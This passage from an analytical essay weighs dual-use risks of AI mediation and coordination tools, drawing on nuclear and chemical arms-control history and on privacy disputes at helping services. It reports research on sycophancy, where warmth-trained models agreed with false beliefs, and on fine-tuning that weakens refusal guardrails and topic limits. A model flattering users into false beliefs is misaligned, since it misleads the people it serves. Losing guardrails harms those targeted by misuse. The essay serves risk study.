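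Some commitments are less dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks* notes that an AI system could bind itself to erase private information, whereas people cannot forget at will. This ability would suit a mediator who holds both villages' secrets. It might also suit conspirators, but it gives nobody a new way to threaten others. A party that can bind itself may still become a better target, since an adversary can demand a binding promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises this worry about tools that would let the United States make commitments on its use of powerful AI, along with the question of how to limit such commitments to reasonable demands, such as respecting other countries' sovereignty.

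A trusted mediator can learn what each side would accept and look for a deal without revealing either side's limit to the other. A coercer then learns much less about the other side's weaknesses than they would in direct talks. This protection lasts only while the mediator stays neutral and keeps secrets.

Verified observation makes lying harder. Dafoe and colleagues mention tamper-proof recordings from the sensors of self-driving cars, which could show what happened before an accident. Tamper-proof meters on the river would let both villages trust the same figures. A device that reports only the truth is of little use to a liar, but it may help an extortionist a good deal, since extortionists often need to check that the victim has complied. Members of a cartel also want to know whether the others are keeping their prices up.

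The protections in all these cases come largely from how the tool is set up: who has to sign, who controls the mediator, and who can see the readings. The parties to a dispute can refuse a mediation tool they do not trust, so its developer has to offer some of these protections to have any users. The targets of an influence operation have no such choice. This is a good reason to think that the field of application matters. But these protections are part of the product, and someone who copies the underlying method can leave them out.

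Researchers do not yet know how far they can advance the helpful abilities without also advancing the harmful ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation prefers to fund work that advances abilities that raise welfare in many settings more than it advances abilities that also help with deception or disempowering others. It has given Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop practical measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities, some of which are also essential for cooperation. Without such measures, a funder has to guess which kind of ability a project will advance more.

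### Does the order of arrival matter?

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argue in *Differential technology development* that influencing when technologies arrive relative to one another can reduce risk. They suggest delaying technologies that increase a risk, where possible, and speeding up those that reduce it. A developer's efforts may therefore be worthwhile even if someone will build the harmful tools anyway.

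Suppose a tool for mass manipulation will arrive in year 5 whatever anyone does, and will cause 100 units of harm a year. A second tool, which lets people verify who sent a message, would cut this to 40 units a year. If the verification tool arrives in year 5 instead of year 8, people avoid 60 units of harm a year for three years, or 180 units in total. The world has both tools from year 8 onwards either way, so the whole benefit comes from the timing of the verification tool.

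Sandberg, in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*, gives a historical example. Nothing required vaccines to come after long sea voyages, and had they come first, the New World might have escaped massive pandemics. Sandberg divides helpful technologies into three groups:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as with the coded locks that make nuclear weapons harder to misuse.
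- Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing the basic technology, as seat belts do for cars.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

A mediation assistant does not fit neatly into any of these groups. It might help defend a population by making it harder to divide, but it acts on disputes rather than false accounts. Sandberg thinks the approach works best when the helpful technology has a direct causal link to the problem. By that standard, a tool for verifying who sent a message deserves priority over one for understanding people's fears.

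Sandberg also says the approach will fail in situations that people see as zero-sum, and is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies because their effects are hard to predict and often mix good and bad. Both limits matter here, because parties to a war often believe that one side's gain is the other's loss, and persuasion and belief inference serve many purposes.

People have also been badly wrong about what an invention would do. When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no reason to suppress Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers translated it and used it to help design a stealth bomber. These mistakes are a reason to be cautious when a peacebuilder is confident that a new social ability will mainly help peace.

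Speeding up helpful technologies has a practical advantage over slowing down harmful ones. A single funder can be enough to bring a helpful technology forward, whereas preventing a harmful one requires everyone able to build it to hold back. But a funder who mistakes a harmful technology for a helpful one can also be enough to bring it forward. Having a variety of funders therefore helps only when most of them judge the technology correctly.

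### Recent proposals for coordination and reasoning tools

Some researchers now want to apply this idea to AI for cooperation. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the research organisation Forethought proposes speeding up tools for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation and treaty verification. It would do this by collecting suitable data, building tests that give developers a target, and making the tools easier to use. Forethought accepts that the market will supply the most profitable tools, so a project may bring them forward by only weeks or months. It argues that this could still be enough, because AI is advancing so fast that a small speed-up might let a protective ability arrive before the danger it protects against.

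Forethought gives more detail in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which describes six tools:

- facilitation that interviews between 3 and 300 people and proposes decisions they can all accept;
- AI delegates that bargain for their owners through a neutral mediator;
- cheap automated arbitration;
- a matchmaking service that introduces people with compatible aims;
- oversight software that compares an institution's public claims with its internal records;
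- auditors that check whether a party is keeping a deal without revealing its confidential data.

Forethought's sketches include warnings that coordination tools "could empower bad actors as much or more than good ones", and that confidential ones could help companies fix prices or a small group plot a coup. States and companies can use the matchmaking service for surveillance if it shows too much of what people want, but criminals can use it to find each other if it keeps everything private. Forethought has no settled answer to this. Theorems about bargaining also imply that parties will sometimes benefit from misleading even the neutral mediator.

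Unequal access is a problem for these tools, as it was for the villages. Forethought expects that some of them will be expensive to run and may, by default, help wealthy actors more than society at large. It also describes software that would find weaknesses in the rules of an organisation or a state. If everyone had this software, people could fix the weaknesses, but a group with sole access could exploit them to seize power.

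Forethought still favours building some coordination tools, for three reasons. The benefits could be very large, and might include helping people coordinate against misuse. Someone will probably build the tools anyway, with less thought for the risks. And a few designs, such as facilitation that everyone can inspect, seem to offer little scope for misuse. These reasons support choosing designs carefully more than they support coordination tools as a class, and Forethought is not confident which designs are best. If someone would build a tool anyway, a project that brings it forward by three months adds only about three months of the tool's benefits, and is likewise responsible for only a small part of any later misuse.

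*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), which introduces the series that includes the coordination sketches, also describes tools for reasoning, such as personal assistants that help people act on their long-term values. Such an assistant could make its user harder to manipulate, but it would need detailed information about what that person cares about, which an operator would also value.

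### Are narrow products harder to repurpose?

A more modest argument for the field of application concerns finished products. An app for the two villages might accept only measurements of the river and return one of twelve schedules for sharing the water. An operator who stole it would learn which schedule suits the current flow, but could not use it to write a rumour or profile a villager. Its inputs and outputs are too narrow for it to be worth adapting, so in the formula for added risk, the chance that adaptation succeeds is close to zero.

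Most current AI products are general language models that developers have instructed to stay on one subject, which is a much weaker limit than this kind of narrowness. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested that limit by giving each model 21 specialised roles and checking whether it would refuse requests outside each role, some plain and some disguised, while still answering those within it. The paper's subtitle summarises the result: *When Large Language Models Enter the Wrong Chat, Almost Always!* Later models may do better, but an instruction to stay on one subject does not remove a model's other abilities, and further training on one subject does not reliably confine a model to it.

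An operator who can get the underlying model elsewhere does not need to break the river app's limit, so specialisation matters mainly when a laboratory trains a new and more capable model for the product. If the laboratory keeps the model private and offers only the app, the public can use the schedules without anyone outside the laboratory getting the new ability. The app's narrowness gives no protection if the laboratory also sells general access to the model.

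Narrowness also doesn't make a system safe if its output is useful to an attacker. The drug-discovery software that Urbina's team reversed was highly specialised. In mediation, a program that only lists the people most likely to wreck a peace deal is as narrow as the river app, but an operator could use its list unchanged. The app's twelve schedules are safer because they contain no information about anyone's fears or loyalties. For the same reason, the app could never reveal that the downstream village is holding out because it expects any concession to become permanent, and learning such things is much of a mediator's job.

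## The case that a purpose protects only when it is enforced

An assistant that can work out what a village fears needs a rule against propaganda, unlike an app that can only return one of twelve water schedules. The assistant's developer might make every user promise to use it only for mediation. On the third view, that promise lowers the risk only if someone can notice when a user breaks it and can penalize the user for doing so.

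The reasoning is that of deterrence. For a user who cares only about results, breaking the promise pays when

*gain from the breach > chance of detection × penalty*

Suppose an operator would gain 100 units by using the assistant for propaganda, and the penalty if caught is 500. If the developer detects one breach in ten, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 500 = 50, which is less than the gain, so the operator breaches. If it detects three in ten, the expected penalty is 150 and the operator complies. But only the part of the penalty that the operator can't avoid deters it. If another supplier could replace 80% of what the operator loses, the penalty falls to 100 and, at the same detection rate, the expected penalty falls to 30, so the operator would again gain by breaching.

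States have made promises of this kind about nuclear and chemical technology for decades, and the results are on record.

### A reactor for peaceful purposes

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries cooperate on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A 1954 US law opened the way for exports, and within two years the United States had signed 39 bilateral agreements, according to *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022), a history of India's nuclear programme. The risk was publicly known. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's programme, told delegates at a 1955 UN conference on peaceful nuclear energy, which he presided over, that the industry would soon give many countries fissile material, from which a bomb was "but a relatively small step".

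In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as development aid. The agreement, summarised in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), limited the reactor to peaceful purposes. The United States agreed the same year to provide the heavy water the reactor needed to run, and a sales contract followed in 1960.

CIRUS produced plutonium as a by-product. Before anyone could put the plutonium in a bomb, they had to separate it chemically from the spent fuel. India built a plant to do this, using designs that it bought from an American company, Vitro International, in 1959. Sarkar notes that the sale was legal and uncontroversial at the time. Because India had built the plant itself, no safeguards applied to it. ("Safeguards" are the inspections and accounts that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use.)

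The checks on the reactor were light too. According to a summary of the fuel terms held by the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and audit the fuel once a year. Canada could join an audit on request. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects nuclear sites, had no safeguards system yet. Bhabha fought the system its founders were drafting, arguing that it would impose "an infinite chain of control" on countries that needed aid and none on those that did not.

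Warning signs appeared years before the test. In June 1968 Canadian inspectors at the reactor found that India had irradiated some fuel only lightly, which yields plutonium better suited to weapons. They thought India could make up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). In 1970 the United States warned India that it would regard a "peaceful" explosive made with this plutonium as a breach. India answered that it did not intend to develop weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

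Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India directly, after a "blackout" of figures on Indian plutonium production. But nobody had settled the consequences of a breach. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), American and Canadian diplomats discussed a possible Indian test in March 1972. The United States could issue a "strong statement" if India tested, but any punishment would depend on whether the test violated existing agreements. That September, an American study recommended steps to avert or delay a test, but it stalled on Henry Kissinger's desk.

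On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device more than 100 metres underground, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Foreign Secretary Kewal Singh told the American embassy that the purpose was to keep up with peaceful uses of nuclear energy such as mining and earth moving. Schneider, the diplomat Singh spoke to, replied that the United States did not believe anyone could distinguish peaceful explosions from military ones, according to his account in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*.

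### What India had promised

It is not clear that India broke its promise. The heavy-water contract, as quoted in a US State Department cable (1970), limited the water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". This ruled out making a weapon, but the quoted clause does not mention explosions or give a test for whether one is peaceful. The United States held that any nuclear explosive can destroy things, so developing one amounts to developing a weapon.

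India had never accepted that reading. Schneider (1974) admitted this in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American cable sent on the day of the test, and concluded after reviewing Indian officials' statements on nuclear policy, "We find no dissimulation here." India had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives of any kind, because it thought the treaty was discriminatory.

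Canada's terms were somewhat tighter, since they expressly covered plutonium made from material that Canada supplied. But they also permitted "peaceful purposes" without defining the phrase. According to a Canadian paper held by the National Security Archive, the standard safeguards article in Canada's agreements covered identified nuclear material, such as uranium, but not reactors or heavy water.

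The facts were uncertain, as was the wording. Three months after the explosion, the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) still recommended trying to clarify whether American heavy water had helped produce the plutonium.

A licence that allowed an AI assistant to be used only "for peacebuilding" would have the same weakness. An army could sincerely describe a covert campaign to calm an occupied district as peacebuilding, and the developer could then only dispute what the word means.

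### What the suppliers changed

Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment after the test, and the Soviet Union replaced it as a supplier. In June 1974 Kissinger conceded to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974).

*U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (Squassoni, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes the larger changes that followed. In 1975 the United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree on common rules, and the group published its guidelines in 1978. A US law passed that year required most importing states to accept "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so a home-built separation plant would no longer escape inspection. The law also ended exports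 to any state that set off a nuclear device, unless it was a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

American negotiators also stopped relying on the word "peaceful". At a hearing of the U.S. Congress in the mid-1970s, officials described an agreement with Israel that barred the use of supplied material in any nuclear explosive, "regardless of how the device itself is intended to be used". Such a ban is much easier to enforce, because an outsider can establish that a device exploded but can't easily establish why someone built it.

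The threat of losing supplies seems to have influenced some governments. O'Mahoney (2020) finds that the test strengthened supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the United States and Canada, who threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries outside it. Italy, Japan and South Korea, which had been holding out, ratified within two years. However, none of them had just tested a device, so their decisions are weak evidence of whether the same threat would stop a government determined to test one.

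India's experience suggests that enforcement might not work. The United States cut off fuel for India's power reactors at Tarapur after 1980, but France, China and Russia each later supplied it. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2005 President Bush announced he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India anyway. Canada later agreed to terms for resuming exports, limited to sites under IAEA safeguards, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission finalizes co-operation agreement with India*.

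### A treaty that makes purpose the rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes purpose part of the definition of a weapon, because industry needs many dangerous substances and the convention could not ban them all. Under Article II, which the Alva Myrdal Centre reproduces, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a purpose the convention permits. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

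Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, as a solvent in inks and dyes, but a single chemical step turns it into mustard gas. A factory that holds five tonnes and has customers for its ink complies with the rule, but one that holds 500 tonnes and sells hardly any ink does not, whatever its owner says the chemical is for.

Governments must declare plants that make, process or consume more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year, and international inspectors can visit those that handle more than ten tonnes. The limits are stricter for agents such as sarin, which have few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of all such agents combined, and only for research, medicine and protection against attack.

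The same substance can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith point out that every riot control agent, such as tear gas, is also a toxic chemical under the convention, so the general purpose criterion applies to it. Police may use tear gas against rioters at home, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

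A rule based on purpose also covers substances that nobody has thought to list. If someone made one of the 40,000 molecules that Urbina's reversed software proposed, and meant it as a weapon, the convention would prohibit it in any amount.

Routine inspection, however, depends on lists of chemicals. Chlorine is on none of them, because waterworks and factories everywhere use it in bulk. In 2023 investigators from the OPCW, which implements the convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. The attack was illegal, but counting chlorine stocks could not have given warning of it. The criterion is the best example of a rule based on purpose, and it works best where an unusual quantity of a chemical is a sign of an unlawful purpose.

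### Four conditions, applied to AI

These cases suggest that a stated purpose binds people when four things are in place:

- an input that is scarce, or that someone can at least count;
- a visible difference between permitted use and diversion;
- an inspector with the right to look;
- a penalty that the user cannot escape by going elsewhere.

Even plutonium does not fully meet the first two conditions. According to Schneider, Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough plutonium for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap or processing waste.

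An AI model that a company runs on its own computers meets the conditions in part, and one with open weights hardly meets them at all:

| Condition | Model on the company's computers | Model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Countable input | Accounts and requests | Only the computer chips that run it |
| Visible diversion | The company can see the text but not what the user does with it | The developer sees neither |
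| Inspector | The company, or someone it lets in | Nobody, unless the user agrees |
| Penalty | Loss of the account | A lawsuit, if the developer can identify the user |

Hosting a model differs from releasing its weights much as India's Tarapur reactors differed from its CIRUS reactor. Sarkar writes that American officials wanted India to buy the Tarapur reactors, which ran on enriched uranium, partly because India would then depend on the United States for fuel. A company that hosts its own model has a similar hold over its users, who must go back to it for every answer. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could mine for itself, so Canada had much less of a hold once the reactor was running. A developer that releases its model's weights has even less, since users can copy the weights as well as run them.

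A hosting company could borrow the convention's test of types and quantities. A mediator in the river dispute might draft a few hundred messages in a season. Mediation does not require an account to draft 50,000, each in the voice of a different villager. But an operator could spread those messages over 500 accounts, and each account would look normal with only 100. A single message in a neighbour's voice is even weaker evidence of misuse, because a trainer might want it for a role-play with student mediators.

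Closer inspection is especially hard in mediation because the work is confidential. To tell whether a user is mediating, someone may have to read what each side of a war privately fears and might concede. The parties would have good reason to refuse, and a developer that promised them secrecy would give up much of its ability to enforce the purpose. The developer also has a commercial reason not to inspect paying customers too closely. Canada's atomic energy company was in a similar position, since it hoped the reactor would give it a foothold in the Indian market.

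Losing an account is a weak penalty for an operator who can do the same job with an open model, just as losing American fuel was a weaker penalty for India because France would supply it. AI laws and company policies can therefore protect most where the hosted model can do something that no freely available model can. A developer who releases open weights has its main chance to enforce a purpose before publication, since an anonymous user can ignore a licence.

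Computer chips are the most promising input to count, because training a leading model takes a great many of them. But counting chips cannot identify the people who run small models, which need very few. The persuasive agent that Ma and colleagues built, for example, uses an open model that fits on a single graphics card.

Knowledge is even harder to control. Squassoni observes that IAEA safeguards can ensure that India does not divert nuclear material, but they don't stop engineers from applying what they learn at a civilian reactor to a similar military one. Similarly, a company that revokes access to its mediation assistant can't make a former user forget how the assistant's prompts draw out a person's fears.

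### Promises that held without inspectors

People often keep promises that nobody checks. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had no inspectors, and for the United States it was in effect a ban on the first use of chemical weapons, according to the U.S. government's analysis of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it in battle against one another. India's claim to peaceful intentions also had some substance. The National Security Archive notes that India's government made no basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s, years after it had shown that it could build a device. If states at odds with their neighbours can show this restraint, mediators and AI developers presumably can too, and many of them belong to professions with codes of conduct.

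But the threat of retaliation backed the restraint over gas. Soldiers notice a gas attack, and each side expected the other to respond with gas. Italy, which had also accepted the protocol, used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate.

Purpose rules face a harder test from secret preparations than from open attacks, and their record there is worse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a purpose rule much like the chemical one. It bans agents in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, which had helped write it, ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. An influence operation is more like a secret weapons programme than a gas attack, because its targets may never learn that it happened.

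A leader's sincere promise can also fail to bind his successors. Abraham and Ramana recount that in 1957 Prime Minister Nehru publicly ruled out any evil use of atomic energy by India, "whatever might happen". He died in 1964, and his successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, essentially approved work towards a peaceful nuclear explosion. Squassoni concludes that the 1998 tests leave little doubt that India used the experience of its 1974 explosion in a weapons programme. The ability had remained after the purpose changed, so by then nobody had to deceive anyone about the original purpose.

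A promise is also more likely to be broken when more people must keep it. If each has a 1% chance of breaking it, five governments will commit 0.05 breaches on average, while 10,000 people who download a model will commit 100. Most propaganda campaigns do far less harm than a nuclear weapon, so a norm that restrains the other 9,900 people may still be well worth having. But covert operators are likely to be among the 100 who break it.

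## The case that a helping role adds risk

Building an AI system to help people can create new dangers. Developers train such a system to be warm, which can make it less accurate, and the extra training can weaken its guardrails. Its users tell it things they tell few other people, and they may believe what it tells them. Because everyone involved means well, it's possible that nobody will ask how an operator would use it. These effects could raise every factor in the formula for added risk.

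### Warmth and accuracy

A therapy or mediation assistant has to seem kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of training models to seem this way. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations. According to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions were to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while preserving every fact. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models on the rewritten replies.

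They tested each model before and after on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions was 7.4. The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

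| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the warm models clearly did worst with users who were sad or mistaken. In the paper's example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees that the Earth is flat.

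The warmth itself seems to cause the added errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

In mediation, the danger is that an assistant will agree with whatever each side already fears. Suppose an operator has spread a rumour that the downstream village plans to drain the river. A frightened upstream villager asks the mediator's assistant about it and adds, "I think it's true." If the assistant agrees, it confirms the rumour without the operator needing any access to the assistant. Bergen and Kraus saw a milder version of this problem when their first assistant affirmed students' statements about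 twice as often as human mediators did.

The warmth study used only questions with well-established answers, though, and none about local rumours. The models it tested are also well behind today's best. Ibrahim and colleagues trained them on ordinary conversations, so an app trained on more intimate ones might do worse. They also note that companies may train more carefully, and that users may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question.

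The effect may be avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that are "warm but honest", such as those of skilled therapists, who have to disagree with clients without driving them away. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another remedy, which uses less agreeable personas in the training data. The researchers tried this on mental health support dialogues, among others, but describe the safety gains as "directional" and advise against clinical use without evaluation by professionals.

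### Harmless training, weaker guardrails

Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later studies that agree. Developers can't easily prevent this by screening the data, because a toxicity filter would find nothing to remove.

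The effect is common but not universal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on 138 model versions fine-tuned on harmless data, 84 of which complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original models. As the title indicates, the models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the training seems to have changed how the models responded to harmful requests rather than whether they could recognise them.

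Training a model for medicine can also make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found no significant overall gain in safety. One medical family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer, but three others, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe. The researchers' explanation is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions also weakened refusals. A method that protects the parts of the model involved in refusing largely prevented this but slightly reduced medical performance.

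Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, perhaps because they had deliberately kept refusals among the training conversations. The choice of safety measure also matters, since *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that a model can answer a dangerous request harmlessly instead of refusing it. In one small model, both refusals and harmful answers became rarer with further training.

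A model fine-tuned for accounting could lose its guardrails in the same way, so this risk is not specific to helping fields. It also makes no difference to an operator with an open-weight model, who can train the guardrails away on purpose. The risk matters most when a charity or clinic fine-tunes a powerful model whose weights the developer keeps private. If the developer's general chatbot refuses to write a message that pretends to come from a neighbour, but the charity's version agrees, the operator will open an account with the charity.

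### What happened to three archives

People have to reveal a great deal to get help, and the records remain after the conversation ends. Three American disputes show where those records can end up.

Crisis Text Line is a non-profit whose volunteers counsel people in crisis by text message. Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, found in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that from February 2016 the organisation promised on a web page for researchers that it would "NEVER share data" for commercial use, until it removed the promise in July 2017. In January 2018 it licensed its transcripts, stripped of identifying details, to Loris.ai, a new for-profit company with the same chief executive. Loris used them to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment in a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends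 data-sharing relationship*. In this clear case of transfer, conversations with people in crisis helped to build customer service software.

The people responsible thought they were doing good. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022), a founding board member, explains that the board refused to sell the data outright but approved Loris, partly because its stake in the company might one day pay for crisis counselling. boyd voted in favour in the hope that teaching more people the counsellors' skills would reduce the need for a crisis line. The terms of service permitted sharing data with Loris, but boyd knew that "no one would read" them.

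Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022. Three days later Crisis Text Line ended it and asked Loris to delete the data, according to Eysenbach (2025) in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*. Crisis Text Line's current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), says in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* that Loris had accessed no data since early 2020 and that the organisation made no money from the relationship. None of these accounts reports that anyone identified a texter. The privacy group EPIC still held that commercial use of such messages is unethical, however thoroughly an organisation removes identifying details.

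BetterHelp, an online counselling company, shared data that identified people. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the company promised new clients that it would use their health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling. One version of its privacy statement read "your health information will stay private between you and your counselor", Litigation Conferences reports. But BetterHelp gave clients' email addresses, IP addresses and information from their health questionnaires to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising firm Criteo. In 2017 it uploaded the email addresses of nearly two million current and former clients to Facebook, according to Fair, who works at the FTC. It also told Facebook that 1.5 million people who had visited or used its site had been in therapy before.

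BetterHelp shared users' data with Facebook so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's advertisements, which brought in tens of thousands of paying clients. It did not limit how recipients used the data, so Facebook and others could use it for their own research and development. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2023). The FTC's final order bans it from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to tell recipients to delete the data they received.

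The newest dispute concerns Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform together with users' chats. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises the objection 42 attorneys general raised in November. The sale would cover more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats are linked to users' profiles and to the risk scores the company gave users it had flagged. In some chats, people confided in characters that posed as therapists and physicians.

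The attorneys general said Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information. But its privacy policy let it disclose "certain information" in a sale of company assets, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records such clauses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder the company had disclosed was a firm set up a day before it was selected. The attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the auction, which the company had scheduled for 1 December, according to Bot Mutiny.

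Character.AI's case shows that sensitive records can build up wherever people look for help, even at an entertainment company. Crisis Text Line and BetterHelp passed their data to businesses, and Character.AI put its archive up for sale. There is no sign that an army or a propagandist obtained any of these records. But BetterHelp used its records to find and message people similar to those who had sought therapy, and a propagandist might use the same method to find anxious people to frighten.

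An archive is also much harder to replace than a model. In the earlier example, a mediation assistant added only 10 units of risk, largely because an operator could do 90% of the harm with another model. If the assistant also holds private interviews with both villages, the operator could not get those from another model. Suppose this raises the share of harm that would not have happened anyway from 10% to 60%. The added risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 60 units, even though the assistant is no more capable.

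### Do people trust a helper more?

The upstream villagers know that the mediator's assistant is there to help them, so they may confide in it more readily than in a stranger and check less of what it writes. An operator who broke into the assistant's account would inherit that trust and would not need to pose as an invented neighbour.

The evidence for this is thin, though the idea is plausible. Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as how much its replies lead users to infer good intentions, so a warm model seems trustworthy almost by definition. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, which found that shaping people's beliefs about an AI beforehand can make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. A label such as "your mediator" might have the same effect. But people can think well of a system without telling it their secrets or believing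 its mistakes.

The three archives show that people do confide in helpers. BetterHelp asked prospective clients about depression and suicidal thoughts before matching them with a counsellor. According to The Verge Today's account of the FTC's complaint, it also displayed a seal suggesting that it complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, although nobody had reviewed its compliance. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Maryland's attorney general said children had trusted Character.AI's chatbots with their "deepest fears".

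However, none of these cases has a comparison group. People may reveal nearly as much to a general chatbot. In 2024, Mireshghallah and colleagues found personal disclosures in everyday conversations with language models.

A direct test would give two groups identical replies from the same model, presented to one group as a mediator and to the other as a sales assistant. Researchers could then measure how much each group revealed and how often it accepted a planted error. The error rate would matter most for influence operations, because trust may also predict whose beliefs change. Until someone finds a clear difference, it is reasonable to treat trust as a likely cause of added risk, but not to estimate how much risk it adds.

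### Who looks for misuse?

A company that sells to therapists may never get the questions about misuse that a company selling to armies expects. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, provides some evidence on this. It draws on consultations with small and medium-sized AI firms, which commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. The firms also felt much less equipped than large companies to deal with these concerns. Many had no staff who could work out a policy on misuse, and some asked for checklists and simple ways to screen customers.

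Boulanin and colleagues asked 15 specialists to rate their concern about several kinds of misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen gave the highest rating to political uses such as surveillance, deception and persuasion, and nine gave it to cyberattacks. A small firm that builds a mediation assistant is therefore working with the abilities that worry specialists most, and it may have nobody whose job is to think about their misuse.

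The SIPRI finding comes from roundtables and interviews rather than a representative survey, and it covers small civilian firms in general. Boulanin and colleagues did not compare firms in helping fields with others of the same size. A lack of money and staff would explain what the firms said as well as good intentions would. Urbina's drug-discovery team provides better evidence that good intentions themselves can lead people to overlook risks, but it is a single case.

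Large AI companies test their models for misuse and monitor how people use them. A small firm that builds its app on a large company's model gets some of this protection automatically. If the firm fine-tunes the model and weakens its guardrails, it loses part of that protection, and a firm without specialists is unlikely to test for this.

### The duties that come with helping

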